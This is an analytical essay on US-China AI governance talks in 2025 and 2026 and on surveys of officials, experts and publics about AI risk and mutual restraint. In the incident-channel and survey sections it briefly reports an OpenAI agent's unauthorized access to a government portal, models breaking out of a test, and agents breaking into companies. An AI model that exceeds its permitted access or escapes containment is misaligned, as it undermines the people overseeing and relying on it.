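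China has made wider proposals of its own. In July 2025 it published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The plan covers computing infrastructure, data, open-source models, technical standards, help for poorer countries and safety testing. It would not require Chinese developers to stop at a certain level of capability. China would probably gain from carrying it out, because the organization would give it influence over standards and help its companies find customers. At the Shanghai conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships spread AI rather than restrain it, though they may well benefit poorer countries.

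In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarize evidence without recommending policies, and they leave out military uses. At the Global Dialogue, governments discuss AI but can't impose rules on one another. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

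The United States voted against a UN body that couldn't have slowed down any American company. Trump's officials object to giving the UN any authority over AI, even when that authority wouldn't constrain the United States. Their vote doesn't show that they would reject a limit they negotiated with China alone.

### Beijing, May 2026

Before Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, officials were considering three dangers as topics for an AI dialogue, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fudan University cites. These were the failure or escape of advanced models, uncontrolled behavior by autonomous weapons, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models. A serious agreement on the third would have put China at some disadvantage, since free models help it win foreign users.

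Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, was answering a question at a daily briefing on May 19 when he said the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. The White House presented the visit mainly as a commercial success. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry.

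Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the agreement. The White House promoted sales of aircraft and farm goods and called new boards for trade and investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement. Beijing emphasized "strategic stability," which it took to include respect for its core interests, above all Taiwan. Liu doesn't list an AI dialogue among the results the White House promoted, and she thinks the trade board will leave AI out. China seems to have been keener to publicize the dialogue, as one would expect from the country that is behind in AI, whether or not it feared a catastrophe.

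### Washington, September 2026

By July the United States and China were planning talks for September, their first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

Both governments initially reacted badly when American company heads called for a slowdown that month. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China compete. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's reaction counts slightly against the suspicion that Beijing talks about safety only to catch up, because the country that is behind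 usually gains if the leader slows down. But Amodei also wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power, so Beijing had reason to distrust him whatever it thought of a slowdown.

At their September 24 meeting, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Few leaders have come so close to ranking AI outcomes in public. It is unclear from the remark whether he would be as reluctant if China also had to follow the guardrails.

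The White House and China's State Council used almost the same words to announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, while the State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said it would meet in November. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials kept calling it AI, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026).

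Neither government's announcement names a particular danger. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the leaders' talks, Xi suggested that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. China's Foreign Ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but its one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

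Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon ruled out a more ambitious outcome. He wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control," according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 10 Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command." Shared tests could eventually help them agree on how to measure a model's abilities, which they would have to do before limiting them. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

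Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account also includes a call by Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism.

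Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions." He then said that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. These three rules would have very different effects. Since about 1980, navies have relied on automatic guns to defend warships against incoming missiles. If a person had to approve every military decision, those guns couldn't fire until a sailor agreed. If the rule required only that a person launch each major operation, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of later choices to drones.

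Only the American side reported this understanding in any detail. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how it would work. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or Bessent may have presented Xi's general call for human control as an agreement. The White House had already announced an agreed name for AI that Chinese officials didn't adopt, which is a reason to wait for Beijing's version.

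| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Reported mainly by one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trade deals and two new boards | Strategic stability; agreement to hold an AI dialogue | AI dialogue (China) |
| Washington, September | "SI" dialogue by November; incident channel | "AI" dialogue in November; incident channel | Agreed name for the technology (US); joint prevention of misuse, as Xi's suggestion (China) |
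| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military decisions | Xi's call for human control; Trump's call for cooperation | Military understanding (US) |

### The cost of keeping each promise

| Promise or proposal | Who accepted it | What keeping it requires | Capability given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Study risks and keep meeting | None |
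| Geneva talks (2024) | US and China | Attend | None |
| Human control of nuclear weapons use (2024) | US and China | Leave the decision to people | Very little |
| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 signatories, but not the US or UK | Follow general principles | None |
| Chinese action plan and world organization (2025) | China and some partners | Share technology and standards | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | General Assembly; the US later opposed the panel's members | Receive reports and attend | None |
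| SI or AI dialogue (2026) | US and China | Exchange views and perhaps testing methods | None, but some secrecy |
| Incident channel (2026) | US and China | Warn the other side | None, but some secrecy |
| Human involvement in military decisions (2026) | US and China, according to the US | Keep people in major decisions | Little or a lot, depending on "major" |

The incident channel could have bigger drawbacks than it seems to. A government that warns its rival about a runaway model also reveals that the model exists, what it can do and how its developer lost control of it. Officials would have to disclose all this during an emergency.

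So far, the United States and China can easily avoid alerting each other to AI incidents, because nobody has said publicly what counts as one. Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. It could plausibly have decided that an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June didn't qualify. The public statements also don't identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

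By this test, no major government has shown that it would choose mutual restraint over a lead. The promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions come closest, but neither limits how capable a model can be.

### Trade officials in charge

Before the September summit, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes economic and trade talks and mentions AI only in its last sentence. By contrast, diplomats and technology officials led the 2024 talks in Geneva.

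Part of the reason is that the trade teams already meet often. Researchers at Fudan University describe this channel as relatively frequent and stable. The administration also runs much of the relationship, not just AI, through the two leaders and senior foreign policy, trade and economic officials (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But the Fudan researchers expect the change to shift the dialogue toward trade-related questions such as export controls.

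The choice of negotiators fits the view that governments mainly want growth from AI. If Washington and Beijing saw AI mainly as a threat to human survival, they would probably have given a larger public role to people who know how to test models or inspect computing centers. Nuclear negotiators relied heavily on weapons scientists because diplomats couldn't tell on their own what a seismometer or satellite would detect. But the trade teams may have undisclosed technical advisers, and they could bring in more if the talks became serious.

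Trade officials could also make a limit easier to negotiate. For example, China might admit inspectors in return for better chips, which arms control specialists would have no authority to offer. But a quarrel over tariffs could then end the safety talks too. At the September summit the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. China has broken off security talks over an unrelated dispute before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control consultations because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

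### Only what is free, or cheap steps first

A skeptic could read this record as showing that governments sign only agreements that require them to give up nothing. Several American analysts hold a version of this view about China. Fudan University reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, considers technology talks with China mostly process, with little substance. Other hawks believe Beijing wants talks to gain time to catch up.

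Bessent's comments in November suggest that the skeptical reading applies to Washington too. He said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. That week, his government tightened its limits on the computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad.

A more hopeful reading is that arms control normally begins with steps that require little of either side. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than two months later they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban restricted both countries, though they kept testing underground. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class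 of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the new AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone."

Such progress can also be slow. On-site inspection of missiles came 24 years after the hotline, and AI may change too quickly for a similar timetable. Easy promises don't always lead to progress either. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then expanded a secret biological weapons program. An understanding that people must take part in military decisions, with no way to check compliance, would be just as easy to break.

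The record since 2023 fits the hopeful reading only partly. The promise of human control has grown from nuclear launches to major military decisions, if Bessent is right, and the incident channel is new. But the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI in 2023, agreed again in May 2026, and gave the talks a name in September, which looks more like repeating the first step than taking the next one. The hopeful reading would gain support if the governments defined what counts as an incident, named the people who answer the calls, and then agreed on a dangerous AI capability to test for, since each step would require a little more of them than the last.

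### The offer nobody has made

None of the declarations, official accounts or reported talks contains a formal offer from any government of a verified mutual limit. Such an offer would say what governments must restrict, such as training runs above a certain size, how inspectors would check, and what would happen if someone cheated. Campaigners have proposed limits, and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that he wants to try coordinating with authoritarian governments, but these are not government offers that Beijing could accept or reject. A government could have made an offer in secret, though neither leader's public remarks suggest it.

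Skeptics can't show that governments refuse limits that require a sacrifice, because neither the United States nor China has had to choose between a verified limit and a lead in AI. Optimists have no next step to cite, since neither government has proposed one. Trump has rejected global rules and new guardrails, and Xi has called for human control without saying what China would give up to secure it.

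In three years no government has proposed mutual restraint, which is weak evidence about what governments want. A government that put mutual restraint first would have a strong reason to propose it, but such a government might have stayed silent because it expected a refusal, knew of no reliable way to inspect, or didn't want to look eager. A government that preferred a lead in AI would also have stayed silent.

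In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battle cruisers, built or under construction. In return, he asked Britain and Japan to scrap ships that he listed. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy less than three months later. Congress was already reluctant to pay for the new ships, so Hughes was giving up less than he seemed to. But he had skipped the easy gestures, and Britain and Japan had to respond publicly to a specific sacrifice. Battleships were also very hard to hide, whereas a government can't yet count a rival's AI training runs from a distance.

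Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their negotiators still had to settle import duties and the future of the tariff truce. The two governments could also agree there on a definition of an AI incident, without giving up any capability. If they failed to, agreements requiring larger concessions would look less likely.

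## What officials, experts and publics say when asked

No government has yet had to accept or refuse a verified limit on AI, but researchers can ask government staff and advisers how much danger they would accept. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank, which asked 111 American national security practitioners more than 70 questions between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The institute kept the answers confidential, so respondents had less reason than a spokesperson would to defend official policy.

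### Who answered the American survey

Eighty-seven percent of the respondents serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. More than nine in ten had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

The participants were not a random sample. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks, asked them to suggest others, and paid 150 dollars for a completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably attracted too many people who already consider AI an important issue. The survey also listed the answer options in the same order for everyone, which can favor those near the top.

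The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence, supported and partnered in the survey. That is a good reason to check the headlines against the numbers, but the answers don't look like the ones a campaign would choose. For example, respondents split almost evenly between speed and safety, and they trusted model testing more than international coordination.

The survey's timing may also partly explain why 72 percent of respondents put misuse by adversaries among the three greatest threats, while 39 percent chose people gradually ceding decisions to AI. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey opened right after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed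 that its models had broken out of a test. Respondents had therefore just heard a warning about misuse but not yet about that summer's failures of control.

"Adversarial misuse" also combines fears that can lead people to favor different policies. Someone who worries about terrorists using a chatbot to make a pathogen may want limits on models, while someone who worries about Chinese cyberattacks may want the United States to stay ahead.

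### The risk they expect and the risk they would accept

The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent. In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology describes the scenario as one with no way to regain control, but wrongly reports that 33 percent of respondents expected it. The figure is a median, so it means that half of the respondents put the chance at 33 percent or higher.

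Some respondents may have had a milder scenario in mind. Only 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050. Someone who put permanent loss of control at 33 percent and such a catastrophe below 5 percent would have to think that, if humans lost control, there would be at least an 85 percent chance of no such catastrophe by 2050. That is easier to believe if "outside human control" means that people slowly come to depend on AI than if it means AI defeats them.

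The survey's best-known result compares the risk of catastrophe that people expect with the risk they would accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't reprint the questionnaire, and they describe the question about acceptable risk in two ways. They describe it in the text as how large a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate to gain the "economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership," but in a chart caption as how much risk would make pursuing that leadership unacceptable.

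Fifty-six people gave a usable answer on both expected and acceptable risk. About 25 of them put the expected risk above their limit, 9 put it in the same range, and 22 put it below. The institute combines the first two groups, 34 people, to report that 61 percent were at or above their limit. If the question asked for the largest acceptable risk, the nine people in the middle may find the danger just tolerable, and only 45 percent think it is too high. If it asked for the smallest unacceptable risk, those nine also think the danger is too high, which brings the share to 61 percent. The institute calls these 34 people "a majority of national security experts," but they are about 31 percent of all respondents.

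Thirty-five percent of respondents set their limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too unsure to give a number. The project page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer* cites Arthur Compton's calculation before the first atomic test as the inspiration. The group below 1 percent includes anyone who would insist on Compton's reported limit of three in a million, as well as people who would accept a risk 3,000 times as great.

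Despite these problems, the two questions are unusually useful because they measure belief about the danger separately from willingness to accept it. About one respondent in eight would accept at least a 20 percent chance of catastrophe for the sake of leadership, as one would expect of people who put relative advantage first. Most of those who named a limit would accept much less. The earlier threshold calculation showed that a sensible limit also depends on what the rival does, but neither description of the question mentions whether China would hold back.

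### Speed, safety and arms control

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Speed of development against safety | 2% strongly prioritize speed, 27% lean toward speed, 38% balanced, 20% lean toward safety, 12% strongly prioritize safety |
| Kind of AI to prioritize | 28% narrow and highly autonomous, 28% general-purpose with low autonomy, 22% narrow with low autonomy, 10% general-purpose and highly autonomous |
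| US pursuit of arms control for AI-enabled weapons | 61% in favor, 10% against, 17% uncertain |
| Effect of AI on the risk of US-China escalation | 54% increase, 7% reduce, 27% uncertain |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the balance between speed and safety as slightly skewed toward caution. Safety is the priority for 32 percent of respondents and speed for 29 percent, a difference of about three people. Six times as many respondents strongly prioritize safety as strongly prioritize speed, but even the group that strongly prioritizes safety is small.

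In the second row, practitioners' priorities differ more clearly from what the industry is doing. Leading developers are building general-purpose systems that can work for long periods on their own, but only one practitioner in ten would put that kind of AI first. The question was about priorities, so the other nine would not necessarily forbid it.

Support for arms control is strong, but it covers weapons, not general model capability. Respondents who answered "other" mostly gave conditional support. Some doubted that an agreement could be enforced, and others wanted nonbinding norms first. Only 44 percent considered international coordination effective against catastrophic risks, the lowest score of any measure, while roughly three-quarters had confidence in testing models. Many of these practitioners apparently want agreements but don't trust them to work. That fits the restraint account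 better than the claim that security officials want the lead whatever the rival does.

Nearly all of them would keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but only 56 percent would draw a red line at lethal systems that act without human authorization. One respondent complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk," and others wanted to move resources to arms control even if that meant less capability.

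### What experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts at almost the same time, from April 30 to June 16, 2026. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80 percent expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035.

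CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* asked experts, "how coherent or fragmented do you expect international AI governance to be?" Their answers don't show which outcome they wanted, since supporters and opponents of a treaty could give the same answer. The sample was 84 percent North American, and only 12 percent of those who named their sector worked for a national government.

Expectations can still influence policy, since a government that expects a refusal may never make an offer. The largest group of experts thought that binding rules, if they emerged, would most likely result from an agreement between the United States and China. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call such an agreement "a dim prospect." More than 70 percent of respondents, who answered before the July break-ins, thought a serious accident would make governance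 more coherent.

An MIT-led study of 272 experts in 37 countries found that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 risk categories had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study itself, reports that five categories stayed above 10 percent even with pragmatic precautions. Those five include environmental harm and inequality as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so the study doesn't show how many of these experts fear losing control of AI.

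### Thin evidence from China and Europe

Outsiders have much less evidence about opinion in China. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, whose graduates often become influential (*Survey*, 2024). One question, which came close to asking about mutual restraint, proposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. Forty-three percent of students opposed the pause and 35 percent supported it. In American polls from 2023 that Corvino and Li cite, 51 to 61 percent supported a similar pause.

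About 61 percent of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 85 percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. But 64 percent rejected the idea that AI could threaten the human race, and misaligned AI came last in their ranking of likely causes of human extinction. Their opposition to a pause may therefore come more from doubt about the danger than from a wish to win the AI race.

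Corvino and Li warn that the Chinese government also favors regulation and cooperation. The students gave their WeChat identities to get paid, so some may have chosen safe answers. The survey also took place nine months before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and students who thought of AI as a useful chatbot in 2024 may think differently about agents that break into companies.

Even a perfect survey of students would not show what the Politburo wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of Chinese statements and the Carnegie Endowment's interviews cover people with more influence, but mostly those who already take AI safety seriously.

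The two American surveys provide almost no evidence about European officials. All respondents to the first were in the United States, and 5 percent of the CFR respondents who gave a location named Europe. In December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. A petition counts only its supporters, so it doesn't show how many members disagree or how much growth the signatories would give up.

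### Whether policy follows the public

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) compares public preferences across countries, using a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between two imaginary proposals for regulating AI, nine times. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed at "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI," whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one influenced people's choices.

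Safety mattered most. A proposal that aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that aimed at innovation. That figure includes pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not decide the choice. When the aims differed, safety won roughly 60 percent of the time.

| | Preferred aim | Preferred rule maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Safety, but not clearly | Government, most strongly of all | National |
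| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |

Chinese respondents supported regulation in general most strongly, scoring 5.59 out of 7, just above the British at 5.54. But their preference for safety over innovation was weak. If Chinese people had no preference, chance would produce a gap this large in about 7 percent of samples, above the usual cutoff of 5 percent. Lundgren and Tallberg think the weak preference may reflect hopes that technology will bring growth. Chinese respondents also preferred national to international rules, most strongly for AI in warfare. The Chinese and American publics, whose governments would have to agree on a limit, were the only ones in the study that did not favor international rules.

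Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that policy does not match public opinion. They find the European Union's approach closest to what people want and the American approach furthest from it, even for Americans. The British case supports them, because British respondents had one of the strongest preferences for safety while their government turned toward growth. The comparison is rough because it reduces each country's policy to three labels, and the proposals were about AI at work, in policing and in warfare, not about the most capable models. Respondents also did not have to decide whether safety was worth losing a lead to China.

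American polls also show support for more AI regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June poll of 1,007 likely voters, majorities of both parties' voters chose mandatory safety standards over a deregulatory approach. That month, Trump signed an order stating that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

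A few pollsters have mentioned the race directly. In a 2024 poll by the same institute, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach," as Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* reports. The alternative, which Longterm Wiki quotes, was moving "as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI. That wording makes racing sound reckless and omits the possibility that China gets there first. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt, found that Americans want both to advance American AI and to have safety rules, but the survey, like many strategy documents, didn't force a choice between the two.

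Voters can hold a view for years without forcing a government to act on it. They choose between candidates who also differ on prices, immigration and abortion, while an AI company can lobby on AI alone. Better-off people may also have more access to politicians. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high income and professional jobs also preferred safety, but by 8.5 points less than respondents with none of these advantages.

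### Whose preference becomes the state's

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The practitioners' answers suggest that many would disagree. But the gap is smaller than the headlines imply, because the largest group wanted a balance between speed and safety, which Trump's officials would say they are providing. The practitioners disagree with the administration most clearly on arms control, which 61 percent of them support and the administration has shown little interest in.

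Selection could account for some of that difference. Suppose that all 111 respondents were among the 350 people the institute invited, and that 40 percent of the 239 who didn't answer favor arms control. Support among everyone invited would then be about 47 percent instead of 61, though the actual figure could be higher or lower. The invitees weren't a random sample either, since they came from the networks of a think tank that works on catastrophic risks. A survey like this can't establish what most national security officials believe.

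The survey also mixes former and serving officials. Bridget Williams, one of the survey's authors, said at the launch event that "many people" in the sample currently serve, but the published results don't separate them. The distinction could matter a great deal, because people who left government in January 2025 had often worked for Biden, and a president fills the top posts with people who share his priorities. Serving officials may also know about threats they can't mention in a survey. The institute could publish the two groups' answers separately without identifying anyone, though the smaller group might have too few people for its results to be informative.

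Serving officials can prefer caution and still adopt AI. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton polled more than 100 federal technology and cybersecurity decision-makers in April, ExecutiveBiz reports. Fifty-eight percent said their agencies had deployed or were testing AI agents, but only 28 percent were highly confident that they could do so securely. Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits from such doubts. But the pattern is plausible, because officials whose superiors reward quick adoption will probably adopt quickly whatever they think privately.

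Practitioners advise the president but don't make the decisions. A president can reject a draft order, as Trump did in May 2026, revoke an existing one or refuse to sign a declaration without anyone else's agreement. Accepting a binding treaty is harder because two-thirds of the Senate must also agree. If there were a 60 percent chance that the president would support a treaty and, independently, a 60 percent chance that enough senators would, the chance of both would be 36 percent. A government can therefore refuse restraint even when most of the people in it would accept it, which is one way a state can lack a settled ranking of outcomes.

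The president's view is a better guide to what Washington will do in the next year or two than any survey of practitioners. The surveys are more useful for judging what advice a president would hear and whether officials would willingly carry out an agreement. In China, where Xi faces no independent legislature, officials' private opinions probably matter even less to the final decision.

A single leader's influence doesn't always favor racing. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan discussed with Mikhail Gorbachev eliminating all nuclear weapons, without having consulted his own Joint Chiefs of Staff. American security officials polled that week would hardly have predicted this. The talks failed because Reagan would not confine his missile defense program to the laboratory.
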